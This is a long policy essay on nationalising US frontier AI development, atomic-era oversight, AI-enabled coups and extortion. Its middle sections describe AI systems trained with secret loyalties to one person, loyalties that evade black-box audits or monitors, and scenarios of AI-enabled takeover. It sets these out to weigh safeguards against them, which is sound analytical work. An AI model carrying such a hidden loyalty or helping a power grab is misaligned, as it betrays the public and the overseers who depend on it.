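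Hadshar and Davidson also argue that because there is only one president, he or she could be more closely involved in a single project than in several companies. Suppose the president and a few trusted aides can spend ten hours a week on AI. If they divide that time among five companies, each gets two hours, which is enough for a meeting, but ten hours on a single project is enough to take part in running it. A president who wants something from five companies must also persuade five boards, any of which can refuse and tell the newspapers. With one project, the president might only have to replace its director. Working closely together also gives the project access to the government's money, intelligence and legal powers, and gives the president first use of the best AI.

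Presidents don't fully control the departments that nominally answer to them, because career officials can delay orders, leak them and ask lawyers whether they are legal. Most federal departments have many thousands of these officials. A project with a few hundred researchers, and AI doing much of the work, would have far fewer people who could resist orders in these ways.

### The democratic case for a merger

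Supporters of a national project can reply that they want it to be close to the president, because voters can remove a president but not the seven founders who control Anthropic.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman made a blunt version of this argument on 30 October 2026 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, which describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. His main example is a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting. By his account, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman treats this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair, since a threshold for banning a product in advance doesn't make smaller harms legal. He has a stronger case in his wider complaint that Anthropic was helping to write the rules it would have to follow, and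 that almost nobody outside the companies can see enough to judge whether the thresholds are sensible.

Aschenbrenner's version rests on a comparison with the armed forces. The US military could already kill nearly every American civilian or seize power. Americans guard against this with one chain of command, elections, courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders, rather than by giving several companies their own nuclear arsenals. These safeguards have held for more than two centuries. Company safeguards have a much shorter and worse record. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days he was set to return. Altman said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought it unlikely to happen, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

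The Constitution also restricts the government in ways that it doesn't restrict companies. A federal agency that refused to serve people because of their political opinions would face a lawsuit under the First Amendment, while a private company can usually choose its customers.

Equal votes also do well on a standard measure of inequality. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) uses the Gini coefficient to compare who would have a stake in AI under different arrangements. A US national project does badly, with a coefficient of about 0.96, because it leaves out the 95.8 per cent of the world's people who aren't American. But if we apply the same method to Americans alone, an equal say for every citizen gives a coefficient of 0, compared with well over 0.9 for the ownership of publicly traded shares.

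As Bostrom says, the assumption of equal influence is optimistic. A president, a few senior officials and the largest donors would have far more influence over the project than an ordinary voter. Still, with one vote in about 150 million, that voter would have more influence than a small shareholder has in a company whose founders can't be outvoted.

### What the democratic case leaves out

Under light regulation, a country has both the elected government and the private companies compared in this argument. Voters still choose the president and Congress, and courts still hear cases against developers. Merging the companies would leave the country with the same elected government and several fewer organisations independent of it.

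The democratic case for a national project is strongest if private developers could become too powerful for the government to control. Aschenbrenner thinks they could, and he thinks a chief executive with superintelligent AI might be able to overthrow the government. If he is right, leaving the companies alone would eventually make elections meaningless. But if the government can regulate developers without owning them, merging them into a national project adds little accountability and removes a check on the president.

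Elections and lawsuits may also be too slow. Aschenbrenner expects the most dangerous period to be about a year in which the situation changes every week. Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years. If AI ability doubled every three months, it would grow 256-fold between one House election and the next. Voters can punish a president for what the project did only if the project hasn't made the president impossible to remove. A lawsuit can easily take longer than two years to reach the Supreme Court.

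In June 2026, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, responded to calls for nationalisation. He argues that under nationalisation, companies would compete to please politicians instead of customers, and officials would use AI to control what people can say and read. He cites reports by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which found that state-owned companies remain vulnerable to being used for patronage, political finance and personal enrichment.

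Thierer's best evidence is two recent cases. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over jokes about the president. The steel plant is an awkward example, because voters may well want a government to protect jobs, and a supporter of nationalisation could call the intervention democratic accountability. Carr's threats are harder to defend, but they also show that a government can pressure private companies without owning them. Even so, a broadcaster can fight in court and viewers can change channel, while users of a national project's AI would have fewer alternatives.

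People in the same political camp disagree about nationalising AI. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against nationalisation while Trump was considering public stakes in AI companies, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. The socialist magazine Jacobin published articles on both sides in July. *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public built AI and should own it. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that AI is a weapon against workers whoever owns it.

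The price the government paid would also affect who ended up with power. The Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* valued half the equity of the seven leading AI companies at about $2.5 trillion, so buying them would cost about $5 trillion. The former owners would lose their companies but keep their fortunes and the political influence that money buys. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman proposes paying them nothing and using the Defense Production Act to force them to comply. That would take away their fortunes, but it would also set a precedent that a later president could use against any company, including a newspaper.

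The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett have proposed nationalising parts of the AI industry. In *Who should own AI?*, a Straits Times column, Khanna (2026) responds by asking which part a government would take over. He accepts their concern that a few firms could turn economic power into political power, but thinks it applies mainly to the most capable models. In his view, chips and data centres raise problems of supply, and the thousands of firms that build products on other people's models need competition. He would be cautious about nationalising even the top models, because he thinks state-run labs would probably be slower and less capable, and he would prefer the state to act as a referee.

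### Designs for a weak national project

A government could follow Khanna's division and nationalise only the top layer. Hadshar and Davidson's pre-training-only project is close to this. In a fuller version of their design, the law would ban the project from every other activity, and at least six companies would do the selling.

The companies could enforce part of this. They would notice immediately if the project delivered a model late or gave one of them better terms, and they could sue, although a company might hesitate to sue its only supplier. But they couldn't see how the project used the model internally. The project would have to turn a model into a working system to test it for dangerous abilities, and the fuller design also lets it build AI agents for its own research. So the project would have a usable version of the country's best AI before anyone else, and only a rule would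 prevent it from using that AI for other purposes.

If the project gave the companies the trained parameters, and not just access to the model, they could keep running the last version they had received even if the project later cut them off. But every copy would be another target for thieves, and better protection against theft is one of the main reasons people want a single project.

Hadshar and Davidson also consider limiting the project's legal rights, for example by banning it from making a profit, buying advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying. Auditors could enforce much of this, because financial transactions leave records. A ban on keeping revenue would be especially useful, because a project that could fund itself from sales could ignore Congress. If it had to hand its income to the Treasury, it would need Congress to vote on its budget every year.

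The ban on lobbying would do less, because companies need lobbyists to influence the government from outside, and a national project would already be inside it. If its leaders wanted to influence the public, they could also bias the answers its models gave to millions of people. This would cost nothing, so it wouldn't show up in the accounts. The private companies that adapted the models might find the bias, but only if they knew how to look for it.

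Hastings-Woodhouse would split authority within the project. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to forbid the project's most dangerous steps. Developers would need the board's approval before training a model, after pre-training, before using the model internally, and whenever they gave it access to new systems. The most consequential decisions would need a supermajority. The president or any member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run, but no single person could order one to continue.

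The board would be chosen in the same way as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and at most three may belong to one party. If approval took a simple majority, three members of the president's party could approve everything the president wanted. If the required supermajority were two-thirds, approval would take four votes, including at least one from outside the president's party.

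This design has two weaknesses as a check on power. First, Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board as far as possible to questions of technical safety, so a safe model that served the president's party might pass every checkpoint. Second, the president may be able to dismiss the board's members. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of five commissioners on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has a similar structure and which Hastings-Woodhouse also cites. Hanson said he had received no reason. If members can lose their jobs for voting no, the board can stop the project only for as long as the president lets it.

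Finding qualified members would also be hard, since the project might already employ most of the people who understood its work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from government testers at CAISI and from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. General machine-learning experts may not know enough about catastrophic risk. In one survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic concepts in the field.

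All these designs depend on an outside body strong enough to enforce them. In the United States, that would have to be the courts or Congress, and Congress has supervised a government monopoly of this kind before.

### Who controlled the atomic monopoly

The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret between 1942 and 1945. General Leslie Groves ran it and answered to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and to President Roosevelt. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and that they received very little information. Vice President Harry Truman learned about it only after Roosevelt died in April 1945, less than four months before the United States used the bomb. Congress funded the project, but most members didn't know what they were funding, so they couldn't use their power over spending to restrain it.

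The scientists had little influence either. The Interim Committee, which advised the president on atomic policy in 1945, consulted a panel of four physicists who were not full members and whose advice it could ignore. Other scientists disagreed with the panel about using the bomb against Japan and objected in the Franck Report and the Szilard petition, but neither document changed the decision.

The scientists had much more success after the war. The War Department supported a bill that would have given the armed forces a large part in controlling atomic energy. Many scientists, who had by then returned to universities, campaigned against it. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put the programme under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), made up of five civilians appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The scientists could speak freely because the bomb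 was no longer secret and they had other employers. Researchers in a permanent national AI project might have neither advantage.

The 1946 act kept the monopoly. The AEC owned all the country's fissile material, which is the fuel for bombs and reactors, and private companies could not own the plants that made it. The act made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. It also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber of Congress, to supervise all this.

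The committee was probably the strongest legislative check that Congress has ever placed on a secret technology. *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 report by the Congressional Research Service, describes it as the only joint committee in modern times that could write legislation. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee's demands for information arguably have no equivalent today. In 1951 Congress also gave it a legislative veto, which let it cancel actions proposed by the AEC, the White House and even the military. According to Power Magazine, the committee won most of the disputes that followed.

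But the committee's strength did little for anyone outside it. It based its decisions on secret testimony, which it could release or withhold as it liked, so other members of Congress had to take its word. The AEC soon learned to use the committee as protection against the White House. The committee's 18 legislators had become another centre of power in the country, but ordinary citizens had hardly any more say than before. The committee had existed for 28 years before a bill requiring it to report every year to both chambers reached President Ford in December 1974, as the White House memorandum *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974) records.

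The checks on the US nuclear programme did little to constrain President Truman's decision to build the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme, and three of the five commissioners also advised against it. Their advice did not bind Truman, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the joint congressional committee overseeing the AEC, pressed for the bomb. Truman approved it in January 1950. In 1954 the AEC revoked the security clearance of Oppenheimer, the programme's best-known critic, which ended his official career.

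Secrecy also hid abuse. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, most of them without informed consent. The public didn't learn the patients' names until the 1990s.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 loosened the monopoly by letting companies build and run reactors under a government licence, although the government kept owning the fuel for another ten years. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same course, with private civilian uses flourishing once the danger has passed. The public lost little in the eight years between the two acts, because no nuclear power industry existed yet. With AI, the government would restrict something that more than a billion people already use.

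The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974. Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977.

The monopoly didn't turn the United States into a dictatorship. Control of the arsenal passed peacefully from one party to the other in 1953, 1961, 1969 and 1977, so the most important check held throughout. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that American institutions can contain a terrible weapon. The checks on particular decisions were much weaker, and they worked best once people outside the programme knew what it was doing.

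### Could Congress do the same for AI?

Congress could set up another joint committee, but it couldn't give it the same powers, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that legislative vetoes are unconstitutional. Trout (2026), in *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha*, describes the powers Congress still has. It can require reports, make an agency announce a decision and wait before acting on it, and give itself a fast procedure for passing a law to stop the decision. But the president can veto that law.

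| Way to stop the project | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Joint committee's veto, from 1951 | A majority of 18 committee members |
| Refusing it new money | A majority in either chamber |
| Passing a law that the president signs | A majority in both chambers |
| Passing a law over the president's veto | 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, if all vote |

A president who wanted the project to go ahead could veto a law against it, and would need only 34 senators to uphold the veto. The best check Congress has left is therefore to refuse funding, which works only if members know what the project is doing and the project can't pay for itself. Aschenbrenner wants to avoid the secrecy of the 1940s and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. That would give senators some influence over who ran the project at the start, but not over what those officials did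 later.

Congress may not want a strong committee anyway. The 9/11 Commission recommended a joint committee for intelligence, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Congressional Research Service reported that the Senate changed its committees in October 2004 without creating the joint committee, and that neither chamber's intelligence bill included it.

### Where the atomic comparison fails

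An atomic bomb is of little use for governing a country. A president can't use one to read citizens' messages, write propaganda, run a police force or replace officials who refuse orders. That may be partly why American presidents didn't use the bomb against their domestic opponents. Bostrom points out that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work. So the peaceful record of the atomic monopoly is much weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

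Building the bomb also took a great many people. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 at its peak, and companies and universities ran its main sites. Afterwards, presidents still depended on large numbers of scientists, engineers and officers who could object or resign. A national AI project would start with a few hundred researchers and would need fewer as its AI took over more of their work.

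In another respect, an AI monopoly would be weaker than the nuclear one was. Khanna points out that a government can fence a reactor and inspect a uranium plant, whereas AI is code and know-how that have already spread to researchers and companies around the world. The 1946 act could outlaw private ownership because hardly any existed. A law against private AI would have to deal with open-weight models that people have already downloaded and that are only some months behind the best. Those models would leave the public with far more than Americans had in 1946, as long as progress is slow enough that a model a few months old is still useful.

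The checks on the atomic programme also had time to develop. Congress put the programme under civilian control a year after Hiroshima, gave its committee a veto five years later and separated the regulators from the promoters 23 years after that. Congress could take its time because the bombs of 1946 were few and did nothing until someone used them. An AI project that was improving its own systems would keep gaining power while Congress debated how to supervise it.

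## Coups under one developer and under several

Anyone who has tried to seize a country illegally has needed help from other people, who could refuse, reveal the plot or change sides. Advanced AI could make much of that help unnecessary. Who is plotting would then affect how much the number of developers matters, because a president and a company executive would need different things from AI.

### Why coups need other people

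In a military coup, officers use troops to remove the government. In an executive coup, a leader already in office weakens the courts, the legislature and other checks until nobody can stop them. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought essay against a single project, explained both in a 2025 AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. His main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

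Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups succeed. Most soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they join whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain. They capture a radio station and announce that the army supports them, or they call the top commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of an army can win this way if each of the other soldiers thinks the rest have given in. In established democracies, soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution, so plotters rarely get started.

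Needing helpers also makes a plot hard to hide. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, and each has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If AI systems do the work of 17 of them, the chance rises to 0.9³, or about 73 per cent.

Coup leaders still need people to work for them after they take power. In Ghana, Davidson says, widespread discontent led one military government to hand power back to a more democratic one. A dictator whose AI systems ran the factories, offices and police could ignore strikes and resignations.

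Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could seize power by using AI systems in place of human supporters. They have in mind AI that beats top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. AI has become much better at hacking since then, but no army could yet replace its soldiers with robots. They identify three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to dangerous abilities.

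### AI workforces loyal to one leader

A government that replaces its staff with AI has to decide whose orders the AI follows. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders they think are illegal, but a developer could train AI systems to always obey one person.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how this could happen without anyone openly asking for a dictator's army. War threatens, the armed forces hurry to buy robots, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, asks that the robots obey his orders. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. Military AI already follows instructions while a human operator is responsible for whether they are legal, so obedience would look like normal practice. Davidson thinks a personal robot army would go against the intent of the US Constitution, but isn't confident that the text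 forbids one.

Having several developers changes little about the risk of a coup by a head of state. The leader can order obedient systems from any of them, and the others can't install more law-abiding software on robots that the government controls. Rivals' skill at uncovering secrets doesn't help much either, because the leader acts openly and claims a legal right to do so.

A chief executive can also demand obedience from all the AI systems that work for the company, and competitors can't prevent this. As an example, Davidson says Elon Musk has altered the instructions given to xAI's model Grok so that it promotes political views Musk likes. Competition does limit an executive's control, because users who dislike the views Grok promotes can choose another model, and a chief executive has no authority over the AI workers at other companies.

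### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. A president can demand obedience openly, so may not need one. A company executive has no authority over the armed forces and would have to hide any attempt to secure that obedience.

The executive could begin inside the company. Once AI systems do most of the research and obey the executive, they could build a hidden loyalty to the executive into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after that. Eventually the armed forces might buy weapons these models designed. By then, the AI would have had a long time to prepare for the military's tests.

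Davidson sees several obstacles to this plan. If anyone kept a copy of the model, an auditor with a better test might expose the plot five years later. A general-purpose model also wouldn't control the drones directly, so it would have to plant the loyalty in hundreds of specialised systems while contractors and military security staff checked the designs.

Rivals are a bigger obstacle to secretly loyal AI than to openly obedient AI, because their engineers have the knowledge to spot a hidden loyalty. Auditors of a national project couldn't trust its AI to help them, since that AI might share the loyalty. When several developers have similar abilities, their systems can also monitor one another in use. Davidson thinks two separate developers would be enough for much of this benefit.

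Having more companies also means having more executives who could attempt a coup, since five companies have five chief executives and a national project has one director. Having several developers could therefore make an attempt more likely, even though it makes each attempt less likely to succeed.

### Exclusive access to dangerous abilities

A small group that had the best AI to itself could use it to win elections, find loopholes in the law or break into military systems. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company uses its AI to build a huge number of factories and robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones.

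A national project would make exclusive access easier to get, because no other domestic developer would have comparable AI. With several developers, courts, opposition parties and other companies could buy AI about as good as the plotters' and use it to find weaknesses in their plans. A president who wanted exclusive access would have to stop each developer from selling its best systems to anyone else, and the developers would still have those systems themselves.

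This protection is much weaker if one company gains a large lead, or if companies hold back their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Access could narrow further within each company, since fewer employees will need the strongest models once AI does the research. Senior executives could keep unrestricted access for themselves.

| Risk factor | National project | Several lightly regulated developers |
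|---|---|---|
| AI workforce loyal to one leader | The president can demand it from the only supplier | The president can ask each supplier in turn; executives still control their own companies |
| Secret loyalties | One hidden loyalty could spread everywhere, with no equally skilled outsider to find it | Rivals can help to find and contain it, but more executives could try |
| Exclusive access | A few officials could easily have it | Harder to get while rivals are close behind and defenders can use their models |

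### A leader who wants an obedient army

Suppose a president wants military robots that obey the president personally, even when an order is illegal. The president has to get a developer to build them, get them through the armed forces' tests and put enough of them into service. Then the president has to give an illegal order without the rest of the armed forces stepping in.

If a national project were the only supplier, the president could persuade its director or appoint a new one. Military testers would need expert help to check the software, but most experts would work for the project. Every robot would also have the same command structure.

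With three private suppliers, more people would learn of the request, and a company that refused it would have a reason to tell Congress or the press. The testers could ask a rival's engineers to look for hidden commands. These are serious obstacles for a president who needs secrecy, but they matter less to one who claims the right to command the robots and has enough political support to ignore objections.

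Getting a supplier to agree could actually be easier with three. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. If the president needs only one, the plan fails only when all three refuse, which happens 12.5 per cent of the time. A single independent supplier would block it half the time. But if every robot needed software from all three, the president would need three agreements and would get them only 12.5 per cent of the time. (A national project isn't independent in this sense, because the president could replace a director who refused. Its chance of holding out is probably well below half.)

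If three suppliers each provide a third of the robots and only one agrees to the president's terms, two thirds of the robots should refuse an illegal order, but the remaining third could still carry out a coup. Davidson thinks control of 10 per cent of a force could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. To stop the coup, the other suppliers' robots would need instructions to resist, or a person would need a way to switch off the robots taking part.

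### When suppliers compete to comply

A 2026 dispute gives some evidence of what happens when one supplier refuses a government's terms. In February, Anthropic's Claude was the only model available in the US military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI had models in unclassified systems and had already lifted their usual safeguards for that work.

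Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply chain risk (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). OpenAI announced its own classified deal as Anthropic's collapsed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described principles close to Anthropic's, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, 2026).

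By 1 May, eight companies had agreed with the US Defense Department to provide AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use"; Anthropic was excluded (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic*, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

The Pentagon wasn't planning a coup, and its supporters can fairly argue that elected governments should decide military policy. But a would-be dictator would also want mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon but didn't stop it. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, about seven months after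 the break. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, still thought it unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement, though the new deals appeared to give it more control over how it used the models.

Suppliers may still be able to refuse particular terms. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told him that it had rejected the clause and that the final contract left it out. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told Biddle to disregard the confirmation. If OpenAI's account is right, it refused this demand and still kept the contract.

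Michael has since called it a mistake to rely on a single model, and wants several so that the military isn't stuck with one that falls behind. Having several suppliers also makes each one easier to replace, including one that refuses an abusive order. It would make a coup harder only if the military used the suppliers to check one another.

### Can anyone detect a secret loyalty?

Research on secret loyalties is at an early stage. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models without black-box audits detecting them. Such audits examine only a model's answers, not its internals or training. The paper also cites a model in public use that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

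How hard a secret loyalty is to detect depends partly on how it works. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a loyalty may appear only when a particular trigger is present, or whenever the model judges that the situation calls for it. It may produce one fixed action or let the model choose what would help its hidden principal. A loyalty with a rare trigger may never show up in ordinary tests.

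Auditors can also look inside a model for signs that it gives one person or group special weight in its decisions. But every model stores facts about famous people, and knowledge of a president may be hard to distinguish from loyalty to that president. Monitoring a disloyal model in use can limit it to small, subtle actions. However, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that someone with access to the company's training process could tamper with the monitor too.

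Preventing secret changes to a model may be easier than finding them later. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recommends protecting a model's parameters, training data and training systems from unauthorised or secret edits. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest splitting the work between teams, having several people review all the code, and storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places. Anyone with the fingerprint could check whether someone had altered the model. These measures have to apply to senior executives as well as junior staff.

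This weakens the case for relying on rival developers to check one another under light regulation. A company can buy access to a competitor's model and question it, but that is only a black-box audit. For a more thorough audit, its engineers would need the parameters and training data, and preferably the training code. These are among a competitor's most valuable secrets, so few companies would hand them over voluntarily. A government could require companies to give access to an independent auditor that hired experts from several developers, but that would be heavier regulation.

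### Safeguards that need several developers

The Forethought report recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers. How much this helps depends on how the armed forces combine the systems. Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a loyalty in its products, independently of the others:

| What a coup needs | Chance that the plotters have it |
|---|---|
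| The only supplier is disloyal | 10% |
| Any one of three suppliers is disloyal | 27% |
| At least two of three are disloyal | 2.8% |
| All three are disloyal | 0.1% |

Three suppliers are more dangerous than one if each runs its own third of the robots and a third is enough for a coup, but much safer if a plotter needs two or three of them. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another company's could shut it down. A plotter would then have to compromise both.

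But the chances may not be independent. If all three suppliers use the same developer's AI to design their products, that developer could corrupt all of the products. The products might also share flaws that would let a hacker take over most of the force at once. Forethought therefore recommends using different developers' AI for the design work too. This may be hard if one developer's AI is much better than the rest, because armed forces would want the best available.

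Shutdown systems also create risks, since an enemy that took control of one could disable part of an army during a war. The Forethought report suggests a simple remote switch that humans control and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. But if the president held the switch, it wouldn't help stop a coup by the president.

### Safeguards that work with one developer

A national project could also train its AI to refuse illegal orders. Such training would help most against an open demand for personal obedience, where having several developers helps least.

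Laws are often unclear, however, particularly in a constitutional crisis. An AI system could defer to a court or a special committee, but if it always did, the members could seize power themselves. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, objected that some good political changes, including American independence, began illegally, and that a perfectly law-abiding army might prevent the next one. Davidson accepted the point but thinks there is no neutral choice, because once a country automates its army, its training of the AI will help determine whom the army supports in a crisis.

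Governments can also divide command. Different officers could control small groups of robots, or a large operation could need approval from several officials, with a court able to veto it. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Requiring a human decision would prevent some mistakes and abuses, but a president who personally gave every order could satisfy that requirement, so a rule against coups has to require several people to take part.

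Logging can help expose a coup plot. If a developer records what its staff and AI systems do, and sends copies to people outside the project, no single executive can quietly erase the evidence. Reviewers may still miss the plot, because planning a coup can involve activities that are legal on their own, such as lobbying.

Shared access to AI gives a leader's potential opponents some of the leader's abilities. The Forethought report recommends giving legislators from all major parties, auditors and others the same strategic AI that the head of state uses. For dangerous military abilities, it recommends oversight by several branches of government instead of wide access. A national project could do all this if Congress required it, but the president would have more opportunities to obstruct it than if private companies supplied the AI.

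Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar hope that some safeguards will survive a leader who wants to remove them, partly because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon couldn't force the company to accept new terms, but it could get around them by hiring other companies. A law that applied to every supplier would be harder to avoid.

### How much several developers reduce the risk

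In 2025 Davidson thought the existing safeguards were so poor that a very well-designed national project could have made a coup less likely than it was under the companies. He thought several regulated developers would be safer still. This supports having more than one developer, but not regulating them lightly. A government that regulates lightly could still set strict conditions on the AI it buys for its army and civil service, but it would have less control over what executives do with models inside their companies.

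He roughly estimated a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might need two uncertain steps, each with about a 40 per cent chance, which gives 16 per cent. He then wondered whether the total should be higher because either a company or a president might attempt a coup. The estimate doesn't compare one developer with several, so it can't show how much a merger would add to the risk.

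Barnett and Scher concede that having many developers may make power grabs less likely without ruling them out. The Forethought report supports this, rating the risk as significantly higher with a single project but still serious with several companies of similar ability. Having several developers probably reduces the risk most when an executive would have to deceive everyone else, and least when a president can openly replace any supplier that refuses.

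## Extortion and other cheap means of coercion

Someone who can't seize an office may still be able to threaten the person who holds it. Barnett and Scher say extortion is an asymmetric tool that would still be available if there were several developers, but they don't explain the asymmetry or ask whether more developers would make extortion more common.

### What makes a threat extortion

Extortion means obtaining money, compliance or office by threatening harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to cause. Either side can walk away from a trade and be no worse off than if they had never met, but a victim of extortion can't. For example, a hospital that pays a hacker for its own patient records loses money to recover what it already had, whereas a hospital that buys software gains something new.

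The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from acting, from compellence, a threat meant to make someone act. A country that wants to deter an invasion can announce its threat and wait, but someone who wants to compel has to set a deadline and convince the victim that complying will end the danger. Most extortion is compellence, but a landlord who threatens to evict a tenant over unpaid rent is compelling without extorting, because the landlord would have a reason to evict anyway.

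The line between trade and extortion is harder to draw when the threat is to withdraw something the victim depends on. An AI developer that cuts off a hospital for not paying is trading. If it threatens to cut off the hospital unless the director publicly supports a bill in Congress, it is much closer to extortion, since the developer gains nothing by losing a paying customer. This threat works better when the hospital has fewer other suppliers.

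### When it pays to give in

A victim who thinks only about their own losses should meet a demand if

D < L × (p₁ − p₂)

where D is what it costs to comply, L is the loss the victim fears, p₁ is the chance of that loss if they refuse, and p₂ is the chance if they comply. Suppose a company would lose $10 million if a gang published its files. It thinks the gang will publish with a probability of 60 per cent if it refuses and 20 per cent if it pays. Paying lowers the chance by 40 percentage points, so it is worth up to $4 million. If the gang is so unreliable that the chance after payment is still 50 per cent, paying is worth only $1 million.

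Paying can also lead to further demands. The security company Proofpoint found that 22 per cent of British organisations that pay face further extortion, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). If each payment had a 22 per cent chance of bringing another demand of the same size, the expected total would be about 1.28 times the first demand. The largest first demand worth paying in the example would then fall from $4 million to about $3.1 million.

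Criminals have trouble proving that they will keep their promises. When police forces took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete for victims who paid. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a similar case from June 2026, in which someone reportedly paid for the deletion of customer records stolen from a company called Klue. A second criminal group then turned out to have samples of the same data.

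Victims seem to have learned from such cases. Coveware, which advises organisations under attack, estimates in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) that close to 25 per cent of victims paid in the first big campaign of this kind, in 2021. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15 per cent of its own clients paid when the threat concerned stolen data alone. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, but the payment condition predicts such a fall when victims discover that p₂ is nearly as high as p₁.

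A blackmailer can demand something other than money that harms the victim little but everyone else a lot. Suppose changing a vote would lose a legislator the equivalent of $50,000 in pride and standing, and a blackmailer threatens to publish private messages that would do $1 million worth of damage to the legislator's life. If giving in lowers the chance of publication by only 10 percentage points, it is worth $100,000 to the legislator, twice what they lose by changing the vote. A company that hands over $4 million bears the loss itself, but most of the harm from a changed vote falls on the public, so officials can be coerced with threats that are small relative to what they can give.

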